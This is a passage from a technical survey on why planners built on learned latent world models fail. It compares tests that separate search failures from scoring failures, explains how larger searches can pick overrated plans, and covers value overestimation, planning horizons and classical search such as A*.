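Oracle dynamics requires a simulator that can return exactly to an earlier state thousands of times per decision, so the test is impossible on a real robot. Push-T's physics engine could not do this because it carried over information about contacts from one rollout to the next. A workaround changed the physics so much that the ordinary planner's success rate fell from 94% to 30%, and Gao and colleagues left the task out.

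### Replacing only the planner

Yin and colleagues' test needs no special access to the simulator. They argue that if a different planner succeeds with the same model, cost function and budget, the model did not make the first planner's failure inevitable.

Let $M$ stand for a world model together with its planning cost, $B$ for the search budget and replanning schedule, and $F(M,P)$ for the share of episodes in which planner $P$ fails. Yin and colleagues consider all planners that use nothing except the costs (or their gradients) that $M$ assigns to candidates within the budget $B$. The *model error* is the lowest failure rate that any of these planners can reach:

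$$E_{\text{model}} = \inf_P F(M,P).$$

The *search error* of the released planner $P_0$ is the rest of its failure rate, $F(M,P_0) - E_{\text{model}}$. Nobody can try every planner, so neither quantity can be measured exactly. But any single alternative $P_1$ gives a bound on both:

$$E_{\text{model}} \le F(M,P_1), \qquad E_{\text{search}} \ge F(M,P_0) - F(M,P_1).$$

If the released planner fails in 12% of episodes and another planner fails in 5%, the model error is at most 5% and the search error is at least 7%. This holds whatever the reason for the improvement, and a still better planner would raise the lower bound on search error.

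The alternative planner must not use outside knowledge. Otherwise, a hand-written controller that ignored the model could solve every task, and even a useless model would appear to have no model error. The rule also excludes IMWM, because its intuition model is a second learned model.

Yin and colleagues needed a clearly better planner for the bound to be informative, and they found one by looking at how the models process actions. In DINO-WM's Push-T training data, neighbouring actions have a correlation of 0.87, and 79% of the variance lies in the means of the five-action blocks that the model receives at each step. The released CEM planner samples the five actions independently, so they largely cancel out within each block.

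The size of this effect follows from a short calculation. Take one coordinate of the actions and let $\varepsilon_1,\dots,\varepsilon_5$ be the random deviations that CEM adds to the five actions of a block, with mean $\bar\varepsilon$. Then

$$\sum_{j=1}^{5}\varepsilon_j^2 = 5\,\bar\varepsilon^2 + \sum_{j=1}^{5}(\varepsilon_j-\bar\varepsilon)^2.$$

If each deviation has variance $s^2$, the left side is $5s^2$ on average. The mean of five independent deviations has variance $s^2/5$, so the term $5\bar\varepsilon^2$ is $s^2$ on average, one fifth of the total. The other four fifths are jitter within the block, which moves the pusher back and forth without taking it far. Refitting CEM to its elites doesn't change this share, because CEM still samples the five actions independently.

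*Rate-matched CEM* draws one action per block and repeats it five times, so sampled plans differ only in their block means. For a Push-T plan, the planner then searches over 10 numbers instead of 50. In the first iteration, 37% of the samples for a block mean are at least as large as the typical spread in the training data, compared with 4.7% for the released planner. The model, the planning objective and the number of rollouts stay the same.

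Yin and colleagues compared the two planners on Push-T, Wall and PointMaze, another navigation task. They used the world models DINO-WM, DDP-WM (which has the same encoder but a different predictor) and JEPA-WMs (from a study of design choices).

| | Episodes | Failures, released CEM | Failures, rate-matched CEM | Share of failures due to search, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 396 | 65 | 43 | 34% |
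| Wall and PointMaze | 792 | 70 | 18 | 74% |
| All | 1,188 | 135 | 61 | 55% |

Rate-matched CEM failed less often than the released planner for every model on every task. Allowing for chance in the choice of episodes, search accounts for at least 38% of failures overall, with 95% confidence. Rate-matched CEM solved 98 episodes that the released planner failed, but failed 24 that the released planner solved.

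Much of the difference between the two planners on Push-T came from where the pusher stopped. An episode counts as solved only if both the block and the pusher end near their goal positions. In 18 of the released planner's 34 failures with JEPA-WMs, the block was in place but the pusher was not. Rate-matched CEM had five failures of this kind. Each planner had 16 other failures.

These results cast doubt on rankings of world models by planning success. With the released planner, DINO-WM failed 13 of 150 episodes on Wall and the newer DDP-WM failed 11. This small apparent advantage disappeared with rate-matched CEM, where each model failed two episodes.

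They also help explain why replanning works so well on navigation tasks. On Wall and PointMaze, with DINO-WM and DDP-WM, the released planner failed in 179 of 600 episodes after one round of planning and in 33 after three. Rate-matched CEM failed in 110 after one round and in 19 after two. Replanning therefore partly makes up for poor search, though a fresh observation also helps the better planner.

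The gain seems to depend on how widely the first samples spread. When Yin and colleagues started rate-matched CEM on DDP-WM with the released planner's smaller spread of block means, its failures rose from 18 to 44, more than the released planner's 36. When they instead widened the released planner's sampling to give its block means the larger spread, its failures fell to 14. But the same widening on JEPA-WMs raised failures from 71 to 99, so sampling more widely does not reliably reduce failures.

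This test is limited because it gives a bound in only one direction. The 61 remaining failures could be due to the model, the cost, or a search that both planners do badly. A negative result is even less informative. On four further models, repeating one action per model step raised success in 10 of 13 settings, but only one of these gains was clearly more than chance. This doesn't mean the model is at fault, since an untried planner might still do better.

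### Scoring a plan that works

Jia and colleagues label each failure separately. For a failed task, they take a plan $\bar a$ that they know reaches the goal, roll it out in the world model and compute its planning cost $c(\bar a)$. They then compare this with the costs of all the candidates $\mathcal{C}$ that CEM tried. They speak of a search failure when every candidate has a higher cost than the working plan,

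$$\min_{a \in \mathcal{C}} c(a) > c(\bar a),$$

and of a scoring failure when at least one candidate costs the same or less.

The test needs tasks with known solutions. For most tasks, Jia and colleagues took a short stretch of actions from a demonstration, replayed it in the simulator and used the last frame as the goal image. For Wall, they wrote a script that moves the agent through the door. They also ran tests on Metaworld, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks such as opening a door, and RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen. The models tested on RoboCasa, including V-JEPA-2-AC, had learned from recordings of real robots.

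| Environment | World model | Failed tasks | Search failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | DINO-WM | 34 of 96 | 29 |
| Push-T | JEPA-WM | 28 of 96 | 23 |
| Wall | DINO-WM | 25 of 64 | 19 |
| Metaworld | DINO-WM | 67 of 112 | 0 |
| Metaworld | JEPA-WM | 85 of 112 | 0 |
| RoboCasa | DINO-WM | 15 of 90 | 0 |
| RoboCasa | V-JEPA-2-AC | 10 of 90 | 0 |

Jia and colleagues checked the labels on 64 other Push-T tasks by running 900 of CEM's 9,000 candidates per task in the simulator. CEM had failed 20 of these tasks. In three of them, the same three that the test had labelled as scoring failures, at least one of the 900 candidates would have worked. In the other 17, no recorded candidate worked, and the known solution had a lower cost than all of them. The oracle dynamics test had shown that good candidates were missing, and this check adds evidence that they would have had a lower cost.

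The Push-T and Wall results also fit those of Yin and colleagues, who attribute at least 34% of Push-T failures to search. Jia and colleagues attribute 52 of 62 (84%) to search. Part of the difference may be because rate-matched CEM is still far from the best possible planner.

Metaworld is the opposite case. A scoring failure there could mean that the cost measures success poorly, or that the cost is good but the model's predictions are wrong. To separate these causes, Jia and colleagues ran plans in the simulator and applied the same cost to the predicted outcome and to the frame the simulator reached. They summarised each set of scores with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success has a lower cost than a randomly chosen failure. It was 0.94 on real frames but 0.54 on predicted ones, where 0.5 is chance, so the fault lay in the predictions rather than the cost.

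In one door-opening task, for example, the model predicted that CEM's plan would swing the door open, at a cost of 0.79. In the simulator, the door stayed half open and the cost was 1.67. The known solution did open the door, but the model predicted a cost of 1.00 for it, so CEM would have rejected it.

CEM makes such errors more likely to matter because it picks the plan with the lowest predicted cost among thousands, which tends to be one whose cost the model underestimates. Among pairs of plans for the same task, one successful and one not, the predicted cost was lower for the successful plan only 25% of the time, which is worse than guessing. When the cost was computed on real frames, it was lower for the successful plan 98% of the time.

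The labels depend on which successful plan is used for comparison, since the model may score one solution too low and not another. Jia and colleagues repeated the test with other successful plans, and the label stayed the same for all 20 failures on the Push-T development tasks and for 49 of 50 on Metaworld. Even when a failure is labeled a search failure, a larger search might not find the plan.

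The goal must also lie within the planning horizon. In Metaworld's usual protocol, the goal is 100 steps away but the search covers only 30 actions, so no candidate can reach the goal and the labels "search failure" and "scoring failure" are not very informative. Distance can matter even within the horizon. When Jia and colleagues doubled the distance to the Push-T goals and lengthened the plans to match, 13 of DINO-WM's 25 failures were scoring failures, while 18 of JEPA-WM's 19 failures were still search failures.

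### Two ways to use demonstrations

Demonstrations should help if the search is at fault, because they give it better candidates, but if the predictions are at fault, it may be better to leave the model out of the decision. Jia and colleagues tried both approaches with a method they call DemoProp, which finds stretches of demonstrations where the agent itself starts near its current position and ends near its goal position. A *warm start* puts 100 of these action sequences among CEM's first 300 samples and then runs CEM as usual. *Averaging* takes the mean of the 30 closest sequences and executes it without using the model.

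| Tasks solved | Warm start | Averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Push-T, 96 tasks | 80 (DINO-WM), 79 (JEPA-WM) | 44 |
| Wall, 64 tasks | 59 | 3 |
| Metaworld, 168 new tasks | 100 (DINO-WM), 102 (JEPA-WM) | 127 |
| RoboCasa, 90 tasks | 77 (DINO-WM), 77 (V-JEPA-2-AC) | 88 |

The warm start worked better where most failures came from search, and averaging worked better where most came from scoring. Averaging the demonstrations fails on Wall because they go through the door at different times, so their mean runs into the wall. On Push-T, averaging blurs the moment of contact with the block.

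In 159 of the 168 Metaworld tasks, at least one of the 30 candidate sequences worked, but choosing by predicted cost picked a working one in only 84 tasks with DINO-WM and 87 with JEPA-WM. Choosing by the same cost computed on real frames would have picked a working one in 134 and 135 tasks, respectively.

The advantage of averaging is smaller than the totals suggest. Averaging depends on knowing where the robot's hand should end up, and without that information it solved 13 of the 168 Metaworld tasks. With it, averaging beat the DINO-WM warm start on 47 tasks, but in 26 of these the warm start had already put the object in place and only the hand was off. If success is judged by the object alone, the difference between the two methods could be due to chance. RoboCasa is weak evidence for averaging in particular, because an arm that stays still solves 69 of the 90 tasks and copying the single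 closest demonstration solves 88, as many as averaging.

Jia and colleagues also kept the task the same and made the Push-T predictors less accurate by rounding their weights to fewer and fewer bits. With DINO-WM, the warm start solved 86 of 96 new tasks at full precision, 44 at five bits and none at three. Averaging solved 53 at every precision because it doesn't use the model. On a separate set of tasks, scoring failures made up 22% of CEM's failures at full precision and 90% at five bits. The cause of failure can therefore change with the model even when the environment stays the same.

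Knowing the cause of the failures did not lead to better decisions than comparing success rates. At six bits, most of DINO-WM's failures were already scoring failures, but the warm start still did slightly better than averaging because it kept most of CEM's successes. Jia and colleagues therefore used a rule that also depends on how often CEM fails and how often averaging works. Over ten combinations of model and precision, choosing by this rule solved 678 of 960 tasks, compared with 530 for always averaging and 517 for always using the warm start. They point out that comparing the success rates of CEM and averaging on development tasks would have led to the same choices.

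The labels were more useful for predicting the effect of a larger search. With four times as many samples, DINO-WM's successes rose from 62 to 70 of 96 on Push-T and fell from 45 to 43 of 112 on Metaworld. On Push-T, when the larger search lowered a task's predicted cost, the real cost tended to fall too, with a rank correlation of 0.51. On Metaworld the correlation was −0.10. For JEPA-WM the correlations were 0.24 on Push-T and −0.02 on Metaworld, a difference too small to rule out chance.

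### What counts as a search failure

The two groups classify one kind of failure differently. Yin and colleagues tested a planner that executes its single best candidate, whereas CEM executes the mean of its elites. When they had the planner repeat one action throughout each model step, successes on Push-T fell from 52 to 34 of 96. In the 24 tasks they examined closely, 35.4% of the planned five-action moves lay outside the range of the training data, compared with 0.7% for rate-matched CEM. The planner had found plans that looked better under the model than they were, and the typical plan reached a state with four times the predicted cost.

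Yin and colleagues count such failures as search error because they measure a planner against the best that any planner could achieve with the same model, and another planner can avoid these failures. Jia and colleagues would call them scoring failures whenever the model predicts a lower cost for the overrated plan than for a plan that works. A large search error in Yin and colleagues' sense is therefore a reason to change the planner but not necessarily to search more, since a larger search may find even more overrated plans.

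The two definitions can lead to very different conclusions, as they do on Metaworld. Jia and colleagues found no search failures among DINO-WM's 67 failed tasks, yet a warm start with the same model and cost function raised successes from 45 to 88 of 112. The warm start kept CEM near the demonstrations, where the model's predictions were more reliable. Yin and colleagues would have attributed the same improvement to search if a planner had achieved it without demonstrations. Gao and colleagues' count follows neither definition, since it records only whether a goal-reaching candidate was present, regardless of its cost.

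### Which test to run first

The easiest first test is to change the planner. For a model that reads actions in blocks, the practitioner can look up the block length in the training settings, have the new planner draw one action per block, and run the old and new planners on the same tasks. If the new planner fails less often, the practitioner can keep it and attribute at least the difference to search. If it doesn't, the model is still not necessarily at fault. A difference of a few episodes is weak evidence either way, so the comparison needs hundreds of episodes.

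The known-solution test can then sort the remaining failures. It takes one extra rollout per failure, as long as the planner has recorded its candidates' costs and someone can supply a working plan within the horizon. If most are search failures, it makes sense to try better starting candidates or a larger search budget. If most are scoring failures, the next step is to execute some of the chosen plans and compute the cost on the real outcomes.

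If the cost function ranks real outcomes well, the predictions need to improve or the planner has to stay closer to the training data. Jia and colleagues trained the RoboCasa predictors further on kitchen demonstrations, and CEM's successes out of 90 rose from 75 to 82 with DINO-WM and from 80 to 84 with V-JEPA-2-AC. If the cost function ranks even real outcomes badly, it has to change, because a better predictor won't help.

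Testing with oracle dynamics is best left until last because it needs a simulator that resets exactly and many simulated steps. It is worth running before a major attempt to improve the predictor, since it estimates how much perfect predictions would help the current planner. On OGBench-Cube the gain was about 11 percentage points, half the gain from starting the search at a demonstration. A small gain is a reason not to work on the predictor alone, though better predictions might still help with a different planner or a larger budget.

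## When does more search make behaviour worse?

Considering more plans can fix a search failure, but it can also make behaviour worse, because the search may select a bad plan whose score is too high. Whether more search helps depends on how large the scoring errors are and which plans they affect.

### Why the best-looking plan is usually overrated

Someone who picks the option with the highest of several noisy estimates should expect to be disappointed. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) illustrates this with three options that are all worth zero. Each estimate is right on average, with an independent Gaussian error that has a standard deviation of 1, but the highest of the three averages 0.85. The expected disappointment is smaller when the options' true values differ. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives 0.54 when neighbouring options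 are one standard deviation apart and 0.07 when they are three apart.

The same thing happens to a planner that picks the plan with the lowest predicted cost. Jia and colleagues write the predicted cost as the real cost plus a prediction error. If $N$ plans have the same real cost and independent Gaussian errors with standard deviation $\sigma$, the planner simply picks the plan with the most negative error. On average, the real cost of that plan exceeds its predicted cost by about

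$$\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}.$$

This follows from how rare large Gaussian errors are. The chance of an error beyond $t$ standard deviations shrinks roughly like $e^{-t^2/2}$, so the largest of $N$ errors is about $t$ standard deviations, where $N e^{-t^2/2} = 1$.

| Plans tried | Overrating by the formula, in units of $\sigma$ | True average |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| 30 | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| 300 | 3.4 | 2.9 |
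| 9,000 | 4.3 | 3.8 |
| 36,000 | 4.6 | 4.2 |

The formula's values are somewhat too high, but they show that the overrating grows slowly. Going from 300 plans to 9,000 adds about one standard deviation. Only errors that differ between plans matter, because an error shared by all of them shifts every rating equally and leaves the choice unchanged.

A larger search makes the choice worse when it brings in plans of a worse kind. Overrating alone doesn't do this. If all the plans come from one source and their errors have the same Gaussian spread, a lower predicted cost still means a lower real cost on average, so trying more plans does no harm.

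Suppose a planner has one good plan that resembles its training data, and the model correctly predicts its cost of 0.4. All the other plans are unfamiliar and bad. Each has a real cost of 1.0, and the model's predictions for them have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.2. A bad plan looks better than the good one only if the model underestimates its cost by more than 0.6, or three standard deviations, which has a chance of about 1 in 740. If the planner considers 30 bad plans, it chooses one of them 4% of the time. This rises to 33% with 300 bad plans and almost 100% with 9,000. The average real cost of the chosen plan rises from 0.42 to 0.60 and then to 1.00, while its average predicted cost keeps falling.

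Smith and Winkler propose combining each estimate with prior knowledge. If unfamiliar plans usually have a cost of about 1.0, a planner using this method would raise a prediction of 0.3 for one of them towards 1.0. The latent planners described so far do not make this correction. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) points out that a cost based only on the final latent state does not keep the actions or the rollout close to the training data. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) describes the same drift away from the training data in planners that use gradient descent, and reduces it by training the model further on new trajectories.

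Jia and colleagues tested the effect of more candidates on Metaworld by having DINO-WM choose among random subsets of the 30 demonstration sequences for each task. As the subsets grew, success rose from 47% to 63% in the tasks where the model ranked the sequences best, but fell from 42% to 32% in the tasks where it ranked them worst. They ran this analysis after seeing their main results, but only the number of candidates changed.

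The evidence from full CEM runs is weaker. Quadrupling the number of samples lowered the predicted cost on 108 of 112 Metaworld tasks with each model. DINO-WM solved slightly fewer tasks with the larger search, but that drop could easily be chance. JEPA-WM solved more, 34 instead of 27, which could also be chance.

On simpler tasks, more search usually helps up to a point. *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (Zhang and Li, 2026) compared CEM searches of 320 and 9,000 action sequences on PointMaze, Push-T and Wall. The larger search raised the success rate of a single plan on every task, for both DINO-WM and JEPA-WM. The biggest gain was on Push-T with JEPA-WM, from 12.5% to 67.4%.

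They also executed every candidate from the last round of each search. After the small search, the candidate with the lowest predicted cost succeeded 15 to 26 percentage points more often than a random one from the same round. After the large search, their success rates were within three points of each other. CEM had already used the cost to select those candidates, so the cost was little help in picking the best of them. In 14–16% of PointMaze episodes, the lowest-cost plan failed even though the last round still contained a successful one.

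A smaller search budget can be enough. In *How Much Planning Is Enough?* (2026), a planner reached 96% success on Push-T with either 2,400 or 9,000 sequences per decision.

### The same search helps one agent and harms another

Many agents that learn from rewards search only a few steps ahead and use a value function to estimate the rewards that follow. Errors in the value function then affect the choice of plan as much as errors in the model do. Chang and colleagues found that these errors can make an agent perform worse with search than without it.

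Chang and colleagues compared two agents with similar networks and training losses. TD-MPC2 learns a latent world model and plans in it at every step. MR.Q also learns to predict the next latent state, but only to give its value function useful features, and it acts through a policy network without search. The researchers removed the search from TD-MPC2 and added the same search to MR.Q.

The search is a relative of CEM that weights its best candidates by their value. It runs six rounds of 512 candidates, of which 24 come from the policy, and looks three steps ahead. Each candidate has the score

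$$\sum_{t=0}^{2}\gamma^t \hat r_t + \gamma^3 Q\big(\hat z_3, \pi(\hat z_3)\big),$$

where $\hat r_t$ is a predicted reward, $\hat z_3$ is the predicted latent state after three steps and $Q(z,a)$ is the estimated value of taking action $a$ in state $z$ and following the policy $\pi$ afterwards.

Adding search lowered MR.Q's score on 16 of 17 tasks. It raised TD-MPC2's score on 11 of 12 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, which involve controlling simulated bodies, but lowered it on 4 of 5 similar tasks from Gym.

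Model accuracy doesn't explain this. MR.Q had the lower dynamics error on 13 of the 17 tasks, and on 11 it had the lower error in the score that the search uses. On a task where a humanoid must stand up, the error in MR.Q's score was about a tenth of TD-MPC2's. Search still lowered MR.Q's performance there by 757 points, on a scale that ends at 1,000, while it raised TD-MPC2's by 234. The dynamics errors are not perfectly comparable because each agent has its own latent space, but the errors in the score are in units of reward.

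Chang and colleagues trace the harm to the way the value function learns. After a real step from state $s$ to $s'$ with reward $r$, training moves the estimate towards

$$Q(s,a) \approx r + \gamma\, Q\big(s', \pi(s')\big).$$

This formula takes the next action from the policy network, but the search picks the actions in the real environment, so the agent may never try $\pi(s')$ in state $s'$. If the estimate for that action is too high, no real reward corrects it, and training passes the inflated value back to earlier states. The search then favours plans that end in those states.

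Using search to pick the action in the formula as well would remove the mismatch, but it would take one search for each of the 256 samples in every training batch.

To test this explanation, Chang and colleagues compared the value estimates with the returns the agents received. With search, MR.Q overestimated its returns in nearly every environment. The overestimate was smallest in Ant, a four-legged walking task, which was also the only task where search helped MR.Q. TD-MPC2's overestimates were generally smaller, but they were high on the five tasks where search lowered its score. This evidence is correlational, and a stronger test would be to reduce the overestimates and see whether search becomes useful.

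### Taking the lowest of ten value estimates

The repaired agent, MRS.Q, trains ten value functions and uses the lowest of their estimates, both in training and when it scores plans:

$$Q(s,a) \approx r + \gamma \min_{i \le 10} Q_i\big(s', \pi(s')\big).$$

Taking the minimum lowers an estimate most where the ten functions differ most. If their estimates scatter independently around the true value, the lowest is on average about 1.5 standard deviations below it. With a standard deviation of 0.1 for a familiar action and 1 for an unfamiliar one, taking the minimum lowers the estimate by about 0.15 for the familiar action and 1.5 for the unfamiliar one. Taking the minimum can't remove an error that all ten functions share.

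MRS.Q also drops the random noise that MR.Q adds to its actions for exploration, normalises its latent states as TD-MPC2 does, and changes two loss weights. Chang and colleagues trained it on more than 50 tasks for a million steps each, with the same settings throughout and ten random seeds. In HumanoidBench, a set of tasks for a simulated humanoid, they ran the humanoid both with and without hands. BMPC extends TD-MPC2 by training the policy to match the actions the search picks.

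| | Search | Gym | DeepMind Control | HumanoidBench, no hands | HumanoidBench, hands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR.Q | no | 1.46 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| MR.Q with search | yes | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| TD-MPC2 | yes | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| BMPC | yes | 0.54 | 0.86 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| MRS.Q | yes | 1.54 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

The Gym scores are relative to TD3, an older algorithm without search, and the others are average returns divided by 1,000.

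The repair removes most of the damage that search did to MR.Q. Whether search then helps depends on the tasks. MRS.Q scores far higher than MR.Q on HumanoidBench, their confidence intervals overlap on Gym, and MRS.Q is slightly but clearly worse on DeepMind Control. Chang and colleagues suggest that the minimum matters less there because rewards are frequent and episodes don't end early.

Further tests support the overestimation explanation. With two value functions instead of ten, the Gym score fell by 0.63 and the score on HumanoidBench with hands fell by 0.40. Using 20 made little difference. When the agent kept the minimum in training but scored plans with the average of the ten estimates, those scores fell by 0.33 and 0.19, so the correction is also needed during the search. Restoring exploration noise lowered the score by 0.13 on Gym and by 0.02 on each of the other benchmarks.

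The repair helped TD-MPC2 much less. Taking the minimum of ten value functions raised its Gym score by only 0.07, a gain that could be chance, and left it far behind MR.Q. Overestimation therefore can't be the only reason TD-MPC2 does badly on Gym. The repair also takes more computation, since MRS.Q has to train ten value functions and search at every step, while MR.Q does neither.

### When moving away from the goal lowers the cost

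Planners that work towards a goal image have no value function, but their planning cost can be wrong more systematically. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (Singh, 2026) studied a reproduction of LeWorldModel on Two-Room. The planner reached 94% of goals that were 25 steps away in the recorded data, but only 26% of goals 100 steps away.

The planner never looked more than 25 steps ahead, but the predictions were good enough for much longer plans. After 75 steps, the error in the predicted latent state was only 19% of the error from assuming that nothing had moved.

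Singh then encoded images of many positions and compared the distances between their latent states with the real distances in the arena. For pairs less than 20 units apart, the average latent distance was 15.9. It rose to 20.0 at 60–80 units and 20.7 at 100–120 units, then fell to 19.9 beyond 150. Two positions far from the goal therefore have almost the same planning cost, and the more distant one may have the lower cost.

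The failures fit this pattern. In 26 of the 37 failed episodes with distant goals, the agent ended farther from the goal than it had started. It reached every goal less than 60 units away but only 6% of those 100–140 units away.

Singh tested two new planning costs without changing the world model. The first was the distance between agent positions decoded by a linear readout, like the one Maes and colleagues had tested. The second was a small network's estimate of how many steps separate two images, learned only from recorded episodes. Singh ran the planner with each cost on 50 episodes with goals 100 steps away.

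| Planning cost | Singh's reproduction | Weights released by Maes and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Squared latent distance | 26% | 14% |
| Distance between decoded positions | 88% | 70% |
| Learned number of steps | 98% | 34% |

In the reproduction, the learned cost did best although it was worse at predicting straight-line distance. It also reflected the wall, as it was 24% higher for pairs in different rooms than for equally distant pairs in the same room, while the squared latent distance was 4% lower. This supports the suspicion that CEM fails on Two-Room partly because its cost leads it away from the door.

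With the released weights, the two new costs ranked in the opposite order. The learned cost has to score predicted latent states, and the released predictor was less accurate. A network trained only on real images was off by an average of 10.4 steps on real images and 18.0 on predicted ones. Singh then trained it on both, which reduced these errors to 7.4 and 8.2. The 34% result came from this version.

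Singh explains this by saying that a nonlinear network extrapolates badly when predictions drift, while a linear readout gets worse gradually. But the improved version's errors on predicted states were small, which doesn't fully fit this explanation. This may be because Singh measured those errors on recorded actions, while CEM also tries unusual actions and picks those with the lowest cost.

Across four sets of weights, planning succeeded more often with distant goals when latent distance ranked real distance better. Singh also writes that weights with more accurate one-step predictions succeeded less often, but the released weights are an exception, since they were less accurate than the reproduction and also planned worse. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026), an earlier paper by Singh, found that of three sets of weights, the one with the lowest one-step error was the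 worst for distant goals.

These results come from one simple environment and four sets of weights, each trained with a single seed. The sets also differed in how many past frames and actions the model received, so the cause of the distorted distances is unknown. The decoded-position cost requires position labels, which many tasks don't have.

Singh did not vary the search budget, but *Aim Short to Reach Far* (2026) did on other tasks, where more search was useful only when the cost function could guide it. With a distant goal, increasing CEM iterations from 1 to 30 raised success from 3.9% to 7.0% on a cube-moving task and from 1.6% to 2.3% on Push-T. With a nearer target chosen by a learned model, the same increase raised success from 11.7% to 62.5% on the cube task and from 3.9% to 52.3% on Push-T.

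### Scoring a moment that never comes

Replanning can create another mismatch. A planner may score only the state at the end of a five-step plan, carry out one step and then plan again. If the goal is two steps away, a plan that waits for three steps and then walks to the goal gets the same score as one that walks there at once and stops. If the planner picks the plan that waits, the agent waits one step and faces the same choice again. It could wait forever, even though every plan it picks ends at the goal.

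Vesessook and Yang (2026), in *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data*, studied this problem in planners built on models like LeWorldModel. Scoring the state at the end of the part of the plan the agent would execute repaired performance on Push-T and Two-Room. Adding up the cost along the whole plan substantially repaired performance on a wider set of tasks.

Neither change was enough for a version of Two-Room with a distant door, where the agent must first move away from the goal. The best single latent cost, even with a value estimate, solved 26.5% of these tasks. Methods that gave the planner intermediate waypoints solved 78.8% to 92.7%, though copying the nearest demonstration also worked well.

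### How far ahead should the planner look?

Searching over a longer horizon can also make behaviour worse. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, explained this as a form of overfitting. They controlled the planning horizon through the discount factor $\gamma$, since a lower $\gamma$ gives less weight to distant rewards. They measured the agent's actual performance with a fixed, higher discount factor, $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$.

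With $\gamma = 0$, only the immediate reward matters, so the best policy doesn't depend on the transitions. As $\gamma$ rises, more policies could be best under some set of transitions. In an environment with ten states and two actions, this eventually includes at least 256 of the 1,024 policies. A model estimated from little data can then make a poor policy look best, much as in the optimizer's curse.

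If the agent has seen $n$ samples of every action in every state, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the loss in value is at most

$$\frac{\gamma_{\text{eval}} - \gamma}{(1-\gamma_{\text{eval}})(1-\gamma)} + \frac{2}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\ln\frac{2|S||A||\Pi_\gamma|}{\delta}}.$$

Here $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, and $|\Pi_\gamma|$ is the number of policies that could be best at $\gamma$. The first term comes from ignoring distant rewards, and the second comes from planning with an inaccurate model. With $\gamma_{\text{eval}} = 0.99$, raising $\gamma$ from 0.9 to 0.99 reduces the first term from 90 to 0 but multiplies the factor in front of the square root by 100. More data shrinks only the second term, so it favours a longer horizon.

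The bound is too loose to set a horizon in practice, since no policy can lose more than 100 here. But Jiang and colleagues found the same pattern in experiments on 1,000 small random environments. A horizon shorter than the true one could give better policies, and the best horizon tended to grow with the amount of data.

On this account, a longer horizon should do no harm when the model is exact and the planner finds the best plan in it. Real planners often miss the best plan. Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found that a longer horizon could hurt performance even when the planner used the true dynamics. The likely reason, as with the absorbing chain, is that longer plans are harder to search with the same budget.

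The problem remains in newer agents. *HaM-World* (2026) plans with CEM in a learned latent model and tests different horizons on four control tasks. The best horizons were between 6 and 14 steps. Longer horizons lowered the return on three of the four tasks while making each decision 3.2 to 4.6 times slower. Prediction errors and the difficulty of the search both grow with the horizon, so this test can't separate their effects.

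Newer planners handle distant goals differently. In Jiang and colleagues' analysis, the agent must either ignore distant rewards or rely on a poor model. MRS.Q searches only three steps ahead and uses a conservative value function to estimate the rewards beyond that. Singh's planner kept its 25-step horizon, but its success rate on goals 100 steps away rose from 26% to 98% because it could use the new cost function to identify which nearby states were on the way.

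## What do classical search methods add to a learned model?

Since the 1960s, planners for puzzles and logistics problems have combined estimates of the remaining distance, like the one in Singh's experiments, with a record of the states already visited. Their models were exact and usually written by hand. A learned model has to meet several conditions before the same methods work on it.

### What the search needs from the model

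A search can recognise a state only if the model returns it in the same form whichever route leads there. The search also needs a yes-or-no test for the goal and a way to tell which actions are possible in each state. Model calls must be fast too, because a search may make millions of them.

A latent model such as DINO-WM does poorly on all of these. Suppose a model of the grid with two rooms adds a tiny random error to each prediction. Two routes to the same cell then give slightly different states, and the search treats both as new. It may have to expand

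$$1 + 4 + 4^2 + \dots + 4^5 = 1{,}365$$

sequences before it finds the goal, while a search that recognises the cells expands at most ten. On a slightly larger grid with a goal twelve moves away, the number would be about 5.6 million.

The search could treat nearly equal states as equal, but this helps only if the model's errors are smaller than the differences between states that the planner must tell apart. The start and the goal are on opposite sides of a thin wall, so camera images of the two cells may differ by only a few pixels. If the tolerance were large enough to treat these images as equal, the start would pass the goal test and the planner would return an empty plan.

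Wrong transitions do more harm in a systematic search than the model's average accuracy suggests. If one predicted transition in 1,000 is a false shortcut, a search that makes 45,000 model calls will encounter about 45 false shortcuts. A shortest-path search tends to use them, much as CEM tends to pick overrated plans.

A learned model can also be too slow for exhaustive search. DINO-WM takes 53 seconds to run 1,000 rollouts, or roughly 100 predictions per second if each rollout has five. At that rate, making four predictions for each of the 95 million states in the Sokoban room would take about a month and a half.

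### Expanding the promising states first

A*, which Hart, Nilsson and Raphael published in 1968, keeps a record like that of breadth-first search but expands states in a different order. For each state $s$, it adds the number of moves taken so far, $g(s)$, to an estimate of the moves still needed, $h(s)$, called the heuristic. It then expands the state with the lowest total.

On the grid, a simple heuristic is the number of rows plus the number of columns between a cell and the goal, ignoring the wall. Each cell below shows $g + h$ and their total.

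| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | 3 + 5 = 8 | 2 + 4 = 6 | 3 + 3 = 6 (door) | 4 + 2 = 6 | 5 + 3 = 8 |
| Middle row | 2 + 4 = 6 | 1 + 3 = 4 | wall | 5 + 1 = 6 | 6 + 2 = 8 |
| Bottom row | 1 + 3 = 4 | 0 + 2 = 2 (start) | wall | 6 + 0 = 6 (goal) | 7 + 1 = 8 |

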